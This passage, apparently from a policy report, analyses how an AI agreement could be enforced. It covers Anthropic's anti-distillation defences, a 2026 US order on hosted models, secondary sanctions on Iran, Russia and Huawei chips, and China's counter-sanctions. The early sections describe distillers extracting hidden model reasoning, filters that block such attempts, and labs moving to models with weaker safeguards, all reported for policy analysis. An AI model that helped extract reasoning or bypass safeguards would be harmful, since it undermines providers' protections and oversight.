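Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the working that it writes out before its final answer. Anthropic tested the value of this reasoning by training models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in a standard programming test, while a model trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Showing customers only summaries therefore reduces what a rival can learn, but the second score suggests that summaries may still be worth collecting. Measuring how much the summaries taught the model would require its score before this training.

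In October Anthropic announced that it had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%, though its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as referring to the amount of reasoning text extracted, which is only part of that data, and a laboratory can still train on final answers.

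许 describes three layers of defence. New accounts have less control over the conversation in which Claude reasons, which makes the hidden text harder to extract. Automatic filters block requests that appear designed to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

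Anthropic says the defences meant giving up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, since distillers pay for what they use. Some developers also have to update their software to work with the new restrictions. The filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but at ten million requests a day that could still mean up to 10,000 mistakes affecting customers daily.

A 99% cut may also leave enough exchanges to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by that much, 1.5 million would have remained, ten times the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a developer can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. However, there is some outside evidence that the defences hinder developers: people familiar with Z.AI partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5.

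Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Strict safeguards at one company therefore mostly protect that company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through an industry body in 2026, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported. But each still loses paying customers when it enforces the rules strictly. An AI agreement could remove that disadvantage by requiring providers in every member country to carry out the same checks.

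### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States also tried to restrict hosted models. On 12 June, a few days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either of them. Fable was Anthropic's best model for general customers, while Mythos was a more restricted model with strong hacking skills. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted.

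Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to an American company's warning to officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the government had given Anthropic no specific details of its concern.

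Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, including Americans, because it could not identify the foreign users at short notice. Amazon, which sold access through its cloud business, said that Anthropic had asked it to do the same for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Of the five checks in the table above, only an identity check could reveal a person's nationality, and providers rarely ask for documents. A French engineer in Boston has an American address and bank card. If her employer has one contract covering 5,000 employees, the provider may not know her name.

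A rule against customers in China would have been far easier to follow, since Anthropic already barred them. The government's legal argument also supported a narrower rule. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against foreigners everywhere. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to the Commerce Department's earlier advice on cloud services. The November rule on rented computing avoided that problem by requiring licences for the chips instead.

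Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such private letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers. Secrecy does little harm when a letter concerns one buyer in China, but this letter cut off thousands of businesses from a tool they had started to use, with no published reason or criteria for restoring access. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

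The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The second letter replaced a ban on a very large group of unknown people with a list of known organisations, which a provider can apply through its contracts. Members of an AI agreement could use such lists for their most dangerous models, but a list would not suit a service with millions of individual users.

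### How foreigners reacted

Rival suppliers responded almost at once. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.AI released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised that companies in any country could download and run it themselves. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could keep control.

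Graylin and Rosenwasser see these announcements as responses to the order and argue that the lost trust will be hard to repair. The order can't have led the companies to build the models, which takes longer than a day or two, but it gave them a good sales argument. The suppliers' behaviour is also weak evidence of how many customers left Anthropic, and Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures. A company that had used Fable for a few days could go back to an older Claude model, which the order did not affect.

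The damage may appear more slowly, in decisions about new products. A Brazilian company that plans to use one model for five years now has to consider that the US government could cut off access to an American one overnight. It can protect itself by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese. Companies in neutral countries would have the same concern about models from members of an AI agreement. To persuade them to give up an outside developer's models, members would need to offer their own on reliable terms, with published grounds for cutting off service and enough notice for customers to find a replacement.

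## Penalising third parties: Iran, Russia and Huawei

Members could offer companies in neutral countries good terms for dropping an outside developer and penalise those that refuse. The United States has the most experience of such secondary sanctions. It has used them against buyers of Iranian oil and against banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. In May 2025 it warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's AI chips.

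### The bank's choice

Primary sanctions alone often just move trade to someone else. If American banks stop serving a Russian importer, a Turkish bank can take the business. Koning (2024) explains that secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this by extending the ban to the Turkish bank.

The Turkish bank gives up the business because it needs dollars. When it sends dollars abroad for a customer, the payment normally passes through a correspondent account, which it keeps at a bank in New York. The US Treasury can forbid American banks to hold such accounts for it. Without one, the bank could still pay in lira or yuan, but it could no longer finance much of its customers' foreign trade.

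A bank that handled payments for an outside AI laboratory would face the same choice. Let F be its yearly profit from the laboratory, D the cost of losing access to dollars, and q the chance each year that members catch and penalise it. The bank can expect to profit from serving the laboratory only if F is greater than q × D, so it breaks even when q equals F/D.

| Bank | Yearly profit from the laboratory | Cost of losing dollar access | Break-even chance of a penalty |
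|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% a year |
| Small regional bank | $5 million | $20 million | 25% a year |
| Bank with no dollar business | $5 million | Nothing | None: it always gains by serving the laboratory |

The large bank should refuse even if it expects members to catch it only once in 200 years. If the chance of a penalty were 5%, the laboratory would have to offer it more than $100 million a year. The bank with no dollar business is beyond the members' reach, and a host government can create such a bank. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to a state oil company, because of its Iranian business. Kunlun then had no dollar access left to lose, and it handled payments between China and Iran for years while larger Chinese banks stayed out of the trade.

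### Iran's oil exports

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and brought back sanctions on foreign companies that dealt with Iran. At the time Iran was exporting about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day. American waivers let some countries keep buying until May 2019. By the first half of 2020, most estimates of Iran's exports were below 500,000 barrels a day. The pandemic explains part of the fall, and the estimates vary widely because tankers were hiding their positions.

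Exports recovered because Iran found buyers that depended less on American banks and customers than the refiners it had supplied before 2018 in countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Italy. By 2025 China was buying 90% of Iran's oil exports, worth about $31.5 billion a year, according to Steptoe (2026). Energy Connects' *Iran’s Oil Lifeline Faces ‘Biggest Test Yet’ as China Steps Back* reports that small independent Chinese refineries, known as teapots, take about 90% of Iranian crude sales. Sellers prefer payment in yuan or Emirati dirhams, and some cargoes carry certificates that name another country of origin.

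The renewed American campaign of 2025 had little effect on this trade. Iran shipped an average of 1.38 million barrels a day to China that year, only 7% less than in 2024, according to *Iran's energy trade defies year of US maximum pressure sanctions* (Khatinoglu, 2026). Its total exports briefly passed two million barrels a day in August 2025, according to Slavin, who also points out that China receives large discounts. The sanctions therefore still cost Iran money. At 1.38 million barrels a day, each $5 off the price of a barrel costs it about $2.5 billion a year.

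China's large state-owned refiners behaved differently from the teapots. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States lifted sanctions for 30 days on Iranian oil already at sea, to bring down prices. S&P Global (2026) reported that the state refiners immediately competed for the cargoes. The war had made oil scarce, which must have increased their interest, but their rush suggests that fear of sanctions had been keeping them away. The threat had therefore deterred China's biggest oil companies for years without stopping China from buying Iran's oil.

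It also failed to change Iran's nuclear policy. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than the agreement allowed.

Exports fell again in 2026, but sanctions were no longer the only cause. In April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. The Treasury also sanctioned Hengli, which can process 400,000 barrels a day and was the largest Chinese refinery it had listed. Kpler (2026) expected Hengli to have trouble with its other suppliers, such as Saudi Aramco. Shipments to China dropped to about 160,000 barrels a day in May, from 1.8 million earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Iran's Oil Lifeline Faces 'Biggest Test Yet' as China Steps Back* (2026). Chinese refiners were also losing money and wanted less oil.

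The United States lifted the blockade after an interim peace deal on 17 June and suspended the sanctions for 60 days. Iranian officials soon said exports were back at 1.66 million barrels a day, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows*. The United States reimposed the blockade on 13 July, according to Liu and Chen's *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (2026). According to The National's *US sanctions add pressure to China's Iranian oil trade* (2026), in July and August China imported an average of roughly 530,000 barrels a day by way of the Strait of Hormuz.

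Brooks (2026) argued in late November, in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, that the blockade was still working, because China's total oil imports were about two million barrels a day below their pre-war level, roughly what Iran used to export. This is indirect evidence, since China could have cut its imports for other reasons. Even if the blockade was working, 2025 is a much better guide than 2026 to what secondary sanctions can do without one. Members of an AI agreement might intercept a shipment of chips, but they couldn't blockade a service that reaches its customers over the internet.

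### Why European companies left Iran

European governments opposed the American withdrawal and tried to protect their companies' Iranian business. In August 2018 the European Union (EU) updated its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions. A company that loses money because someone else applied those sanctions can sue for damages, and one that would suffer serious harm by not complying can ask the European Commission for an exemption.

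Many large companies left anyway, including Peugeot, Siemens and the shipping company Maersk. The French oil company Total said it left because American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, Americans owned over 30% of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on its Iranian gas project.

The blocking statute could not outweigh that. Each EU country sets its own penalty for breaking it, and the maximum fine in Germany is €500,000. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had paid the United States almost $9 billion for moving money through New York for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. That case concerned primary sanctions, because the payments passed through American banks, but European directors learned from it how large an American penalty could be.

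The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the statute in a dispute over telephone and internet contracts. Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, after the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank in November 2018. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued to keep the contracts in force.

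The court ruled in December 2021 that the statute applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to cancel. A company could normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggested that it was obeying American sanctions, it had to prove another motive. If it failed, a court could undo the cancellation, unless this would expose the company to disproportionate losses. Judges weighing those losses should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption. The ruling made it riskier to drop an Iranian customer openly, though the companies most exposed to American penalties might still be allowed to do so.

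France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel, INSTEX, in January 2019 so that trade with Iran could continue without international bank transfers. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. The Italian importer would pay the German exporter inside Europe, and the hospital would pay the pistachio growers inside Iran. The system works only if trade flows both ways, and Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*.

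INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood treatment medicine for about €500,000 in March 2020. Its ten European shareholder governments closed it three years later. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) blamed Iran for blocking further deals for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman replied that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into it, as the Financial Tribune reported. Either way, European governments could not replace the access to dollars that their companies would have lost.

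A host state could pass its own blocking law to protect companies that serve an outside developer. Europe's experience suggests that such a law would do little for companies that need members' markets more than the host's. That balance is different in China, which has blocking laws and a much larger market than Iran's.

### Russia and the order of December 2023

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, much of the trade that Western companies gave up moved to Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order threatening foreign banks that handled payments for this trade. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains that the Treasury could cut off a bank that had "knowingly or unknowingly" handled a significant transaction for Russia's military industry. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New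 Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) adds that a bank could also be cut off for indirect help, such as serving a customer who dealt with an arms supplier.

Because banks could be penalised for innocent mistakes, they had good reason to refuse harmless business too. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 Russian payments a year at a profit of $50 each, or $500,000 in total. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that those payments include a hidden arms deal that would cost the bank $2 billion, the expected loss is $2 million. The bank can't tell which payment is dangerous, so it does better to refuse them all, including those for food and furniture.

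Banks reacted within weeks. Banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia delayed or refused Russian payments, according to reports cited by Cleary Gottlieb. Turkish banks halted Russian transactions for a month, and Turkey's exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39% lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters figures in *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working*. In March, China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. Emirates NBD, a large Dubai bank, closed Russian accounts, according to Sumability's *Global banks distance themselves from Russia, fearing US sanctions*. These trade figures show how cautious the banks became, but they cover single months and all kinds of goods, so they don't measure how many weapon parts Russia lost.

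Traders soon found other ways to pay. China's larger banks stopped taking yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024. From May, a growing number of those companies turned to smaller Chinese banks, and new intermediaries offered to handle payments for a fee. According to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*, trade between the two countries recovered in the second half of the year. Total trade for 2024 reached a record of about $245 billion. The order probably still made Russian imports slower and more expensive, because each intermediary charged for the risk.

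The United States rarely had to carry out its threat to sanction a bank. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which few foreign companies relied on. Sanctions on a major Chinese bank would have done much more damage. The Deccan Herald explains that American companies could have been unable to pay Chinese factories, and that the prices of electronics and medicines could have risen sharply. China's big banks therefore had reason to expect that the United States would not sanction them, but they still pulled back from Russian business. If sanctions would make a bank lose $100 billion, even a one in a thousand chance of them is an expected loss of $100 million, so the bank should give up $50 million of Russian profit to avoid the risk.

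The Treasury and other agencies acted more readily against traders and manufacturers. According to *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, by the American think tank CSIS, 17% of all designations under the Russia sanctions were of people or companies neither Russian nor based in Russia, mostly in China, the Emirates and Turkey. CSIS also stresses that Russia's main technology suppliers, unlike Cuba's, belonged to the coalition that imposed the sanctions. From 2021 to 2025, euro-area suppliers sold Cuba an average of $463 million of sensitive goods a year, against $290 million from China, and the EU's blocking statute covers American sanctions on Cuba. An AI coalition would have the advantage that the coalition against Russia had if the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment joined it.

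### The warning about Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. On 13 May 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, warned companies in the United States and abroad that they could be punished for using Ascend chips. This warning is the closest any measure has come so far to a secondary sanction on users of AI technology.

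General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, finance, service or use an item that is subject to American export law if they know that someone has broken that law in connection with it. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS reasoned that the foreign direct product rule probably makes Ascend chips subject to American law. Huawei would then have needed a licence to send the design to a factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. BIS presumed that they had neither. Once it had published this presumption, it could argue that anyone who later used the chips knew of the offence.

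The same office had used this method on aircraft. After the invasion of Ukraine, it published a list of planes that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of American controls, so that a mechanic who repaired one anywhere in the world could not claim ignorance (Lichtenbaum, 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). A chip in a private data centre is much harder to find than a plane, which has a registration number and lands at public airports.

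BIS at first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke its rules. Within days it changed this to a notice about "the risks" of using Chinese chips, according to The Japan Times. China had complained that the warning undermined recent trade talks, and its commerce ministry said the new wording made no real difference, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The ministry was largely right, because the guidance still threatens foreign users with fines, imprisonment and the loss of American exports. It exempts only people who obtain a chip to test what it can do.

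Officials have also interpreted the guidance broadly, telling companies that it could cover someone who supplies a part for a server containing an Ascend chip or updates software that helps the chip run. Lichtenbaum, who once ran American export administration, finds the legal basis unclear, since a company that sells a server part is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip.

There is no public record of a penalty for using an Ascend chip. *The U.S. Trade Sanctions Are Harming Everyone Else Except Huawei* (Sohail, 2026) describes a multi-million-dollar fine on a foreign company, but for the separate offence of supplying parts to Huawei. Law firms still treated the guidance as a risk in 2026, and Debevoise's *U.S.-China Tensions* (2026) included it in an April review of American controls.

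It is hard to tell how much the warning has deterred buyers. A week after it appeared, a Malaysian deputy minister said a national AI project would run on Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remark the next day without explanation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reported that in July Huawei was offering a few thousand chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had completed no deals. Huawei was also short of chips, and offered those buyers its second-best model because it could not make enough of the best one.

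By 2026 Huawei had more to sell. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August it bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, which would be the first confirmed export. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A better offer was probably more useful than a threat, because penalising the Egyptian government would have damaged an important relationship over a small order. Stan compares the Ascend chips to a few hundred of Nvidia's best. At the rate assumed earlier for the relocated laboratory, 300 Nvidia chips would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in a little over three months.

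Huawei has since also begun renting out its chips. In November a data centre with Ascend chips opened in southern China for foreign customers, at a cost of about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that on 30 November Huawei's cloud business began offering overseas customers clusters of its newest chips. American officials could argue that a company in Brazil that rents such a cluster is "using" the chips, but to penalise it they would first have to find out about the rental, and the records would be in China.

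### Which third parties an AI coalition could reach

An outside developer depends on several kinds of third party. If the United States and its main allies were members, their leverage would vary a great deal:

| Third party | What it needs from members | Who could ignore the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | New chips; large customers | Operators that use the host's own chips |
| Chip distributor | Supply from Nvidia and server makers; credit | A shell company set up for one shipment |
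| Investor | Access to shares, property and bank accounts | The host's treasury; funds invested only outside member states |
| Bank | Correspondent accounts | Banks with purely local business |
| App store | For Apple and Google, permission to operate at home | Stores run from non-member states |
| Corporate customer | Export sales, finance and suppliers | Local companies and the host's ministries |

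Cloud companies are the best target. Suppose a company in the Gulf earns $100 million a year from the developer, and would lose $1 billion if it could not buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. It should drop the developer if the chance of a penalty is above 10% a year. The chance is probably higher, because a cluster of 29,000 chips is hard to hide when it uses as much electricity as a town and needs a steady supply of spare parts. In 2025 BIS warned suppliers that chips sold to cloud companies might need a licence if the chips would support AI training for Chinese companies, as Miller & Chevalier explains. The threat of losing access to Nvidia's chips will weaken if Huawei can supply cloud companies with good enough ones.

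Corporate customers are a poor target because there are so many of them. If 100,000 companies outside the member states use the developer's model and members can investigate 100 a year, each company's chance of being caught is about 0.1% a year. Only a penalty of more than $200 million would deter a company that saves $200,000 a year by using the model. Threatening the few cloud companies that host the model would be more effective, unless the developer ran it on its own machines.

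Distributors fall between the two, because an established reseller such as Megaspeed is easier to ruin than a shell company. Banks matter mainly for large transfers, such as an investor's $500 million or the payment for a shipment of servers. For small subscriptions, members could instead use the kind of payment blocking used against gambling sites.

Investors would probably be cautious, since most large funds hold assets in the United States or Europe. The stock of foreign investment in Russia fell from $500 billion in 2021 to just over $200 billion in 2025, and the Free Russia Foundation reports that even Chinese investors held back for fear of secondary sanctions. But the war and the primary sanctions must account for most of that fall, and an AI laboratory that promised enormous profits would tempt investors much more than a Russian factory would.

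App stores matter only to a developer that sells to individuals. The United States could require Apple and Google to remove the developer's app worldwide, but people could still use the model through a web browser.

Iran survived because one large country kept buying its oil. An outside developer in a small state would likewise need a large non-member to supply it with chips or customers. A developer in China would need far less outside help, because its cloud companies, banks, app stores and most of its customers could be Chinese.

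### The sovereignty objection

Governments that object to secondary sanctions argue that one state has no right to regulate what happens entirely inside another. International law normally lets a state make rules for its own territory and nationals, and in narrower cases for foreign conduct that harms it. A Turkish bank that pays a Chinese factory in yuan for a Russian customer has no obvious link to the United States. The EU says such sanctions violate international law, which is why it has a blocking statute.

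The usual reply is that the United States isn't regulating the Turkish bank. Kenyon argues in *Secondary Sanctions* that the United States cannot tell foreigners what to do in their own country and currency, but it can tell Americans not to deal with them. On this view, which has some legal support, the foreign bank is free to choose. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But a state may have promised access in a treaty, as the United States had when it shut out Antigua's gambling companies.

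The reply is more convincing for some penalties than for others. Closing a correspondent account only ends a service that American banks were providing, whereas freezing a foreign bank's assets takes away something it already owns. When the United States threatens to imprison a foreign engineer for using a Huawei chip in their own country, it claims the power to govern conduct abroad, and BIS can defend that claim only by treating the chip as partly American. That argument would be weaker still for a model that an outside developer had trained on its own chips.

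The freedom to choose can also be rather theoretical. Total, for example, could have stayed in Iran only by risking nearly all its financing. Governments object less to secondary sanctions when they agree with the aim. In July 2025 the EU itself restricted dealings with two small Chinese banks because of their role in trade with Russia.

To avoid the penalties with the weakest legal basis, members of an AI agreement could reserve fines and prison for people under their own jurisdiction, and penalise foreigners only by cutting off their access to chips, banking and customers in member states. They could also announce which services to an outside developer would be penalised, and spare companies that had made an honest mistake. These limits would reduce the kind of fear that made banks refuse every Russian payment, but they would let companies in neutral countries keep trading with the rest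 of the host country's economy.

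## China's retaliation against technology restrictions

China can do much more than a small host state to retaliate against countries that penalise its developers, because factories in almost every industrial country use materials that China refines. It used this dependence to retaliate in October 2025 after the United States widened its export controls, and a month later the United States suspended the new rule.

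### The exchange of autumn 2025

The American affiliates rule, which BIS introduced on 29 September 2025, extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, separately or together. The list had previously covered only the companies it named. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury's ownership test for financial sanctions. If one listed company owned 30% of a Malaysian electronics dealer and another owned 25%, the dealer's suppliers would need the same licences as if BIS had listed the dealer by name.

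On 9 October China announced export controls of its own. They covered additional rare earths (metals used in strong magnets), processing equipment, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The most ambitious, Announcement 61, applied outside China and extended restrictions to affiliates of designated companies, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). A Japanese factory that put ten cents' worth of controlled Chinese metal into a $100 magnet would have needed China's permission to sell the magnet to a German customer. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case when the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. China could hardly have drafted such detailed rules in ten days, so it had probably prepared them for a dispute of this kind.

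The rule on foreign-made magnets was due to start in December and never took effect, but earlier controls had already caused a shortage. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports that May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

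Trump responded to the October controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea, and each government agreed to suspend its new controls for a year. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that BIS suspended the affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks, for listed companies from every country, not only China. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

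### Nexperia and the carmakers

Companies in other countries suffered too. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024. The affiliates rule therefore threatened Nexperia. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself a veto over the company's decisions, and a court soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. The government said it had acted because of bad management, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions.

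On 4 October China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. The chips cost a few cents each, but a car needs hundreds of them. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. China began to exempt chips for civilian use after Trump and Xi reached their deal, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

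An American rule and a Dutch order led to a Chinese export ban that stopped a Japanese company's factory in Mexico. Mexico and Canada lost production, but neither took part in the talks between Trump and Xi. Members of an AI agreement would have to expect similar damage to spread well beyond the member that provoked the host country.

### The suspensions fall due

The one-year suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. China extended the pause on its October controls to the same date, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China also paused measures against eleven American organisations for two more months, according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就调整不可靠实体清单措施答记者问* (2026).

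Both governments can quickly restrict trade again. The American licence requirements will return automatically in January unless BIS acts again. China's April 2025 licensing rules are not among the measures that Jones Day lists as suspended, so officials can still cause a shortage by processing applications more slowly. Trump is due to host Xi in Miami in mid-December, which gives the two leaders one more meeting before the deadline.

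### How long members would need

Graylin and Rosenwasser put China's share of rare-earth refining at about 90%. Its share of the strongest permanent magnets is about as high. The ores are more widespread, so other countries mainly lack refineries, magnet factories and people who know how to run them.

Japan's experience suggests that rare-earth supplies outside China take a long time to build. In 2010, when Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China, China restricted shipments during a territorial dispute. Japan then paid for mines and refineries elsewhere, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60% from China. A single factory takes less time to build. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to finance a large American magnet plant, which the company building it planned to begin commissioning in 2028.

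A stockpile could cover much of the wait for new factories. Suppose members import 900 tonnes of magnets a year from the host, and the host cuts them off. If new factories replace none of the missing magnets in the first year, a third in the second, two thirds in the third and all of them from the fourth, members would need 1,800 tonnes in store. At $100 a kilogram, that would cost $180 million, less than a day's revenue for the largest carmakers. Magnets come in many shapes and grades, so a real stockpile would also have to include some refined metal, and members would need enough factories to turn it into magnets. But the materials cost little compared with the value of the production that would stop without them, so members could buy a good deal of protection before imposing any penalty.

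### China's laws against foreign sanctions

Export controls are only part of China's response. It has also spent six years writing laws against companies that obey foreign sanctions:

| Law or decree | Date | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list | 2020 | Bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there |
| Blocking rules | January 2021 | Forbid compliance with a foreign measure and let those harmed by compliance sue |
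| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | Freeze assets, refuse visas and ban dealings with people who make or carry out sanctions |
| Decree 834 | April 2026 | Punish companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese firms |
| Decree 835 | April 2026 | Order people not to carry out a foreign measure, and list those who do as "malicious entities" |
| Decree 841 | In force from September 2026 | Refuse entry to people on these lists, and stop Chinese citizens leaving if they break export controls |

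The 2021 blocking rules mainly concern secondary sanctions, since they cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with a third country. Decree 835 goes further by claiming extraterritorial jurisdiction for China, similar to the American "long-arm" rules that China objects to. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lists this claim among the decree's new features.

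China has used Decree 835 twice, both times against the European Union. In May and August 2026 the justice ministry forbade people to assist EU investigations into subsidies at the security company Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). A similar order could stop an outside AI developer's staff, suppliers or cloud company from giving training records to members' inspectors.

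The new border powers could also weaken the members' ability to draw researchers out of forbidden work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to do this by offering them paid positions elsewhere, but researchers who can't leave the country couldn't accept. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* explains that Decree 841 allows exit bans on Chinese citizens whose breaches of export or technology-transfer rules may endanger industrial or technological security. China Money Network reports that China has already restricted the travel of AI executives and their families.

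### A company under two orders

Suppose a European cloud company rents computing power in Malaysia to a Chinese developer. Members of an AI agreement order the company to stop, and China's justice ministry then orders it not to comply. If the company stops, it could be put on the Malicious Entity List and lose its assets in China, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). If it keeps renting to the developer, members could refuse to supply it with chips.

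The company might choose by comparing expected losses. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year in profit from members and $400 million from China, and would lose all its profit from whichever side punished it. If members have a 10% chance of catching it, obeying China has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If China has a 30% chance of punishing it, obeying the members has an expected loss of $120 million a year. The company would therefore do better to defy the members, even though their market is worth two and a half times as much to it.

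China may well be more likely to detect a company that cuts off a Chinese developer than members are to detect one that secretly keeps serving it. The developer knows at once when it is cut off and has every reason to complain. The EU's blocking statute gave Iranian customers a similar right to complain, but its fines were small and Iran was a minor market. China can do much more harm to a company that leaves.

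Companies can avoid an open choice by letting a contract run out, quoting a price that the customer will refuse, or selling the Chinese business. A company is safer if it decides before either government has issued an order. These tactics would reduce the developer's supply slowly, though, and a member could not easily tell a company that was quietly withdrawing from one that had decided to stay.

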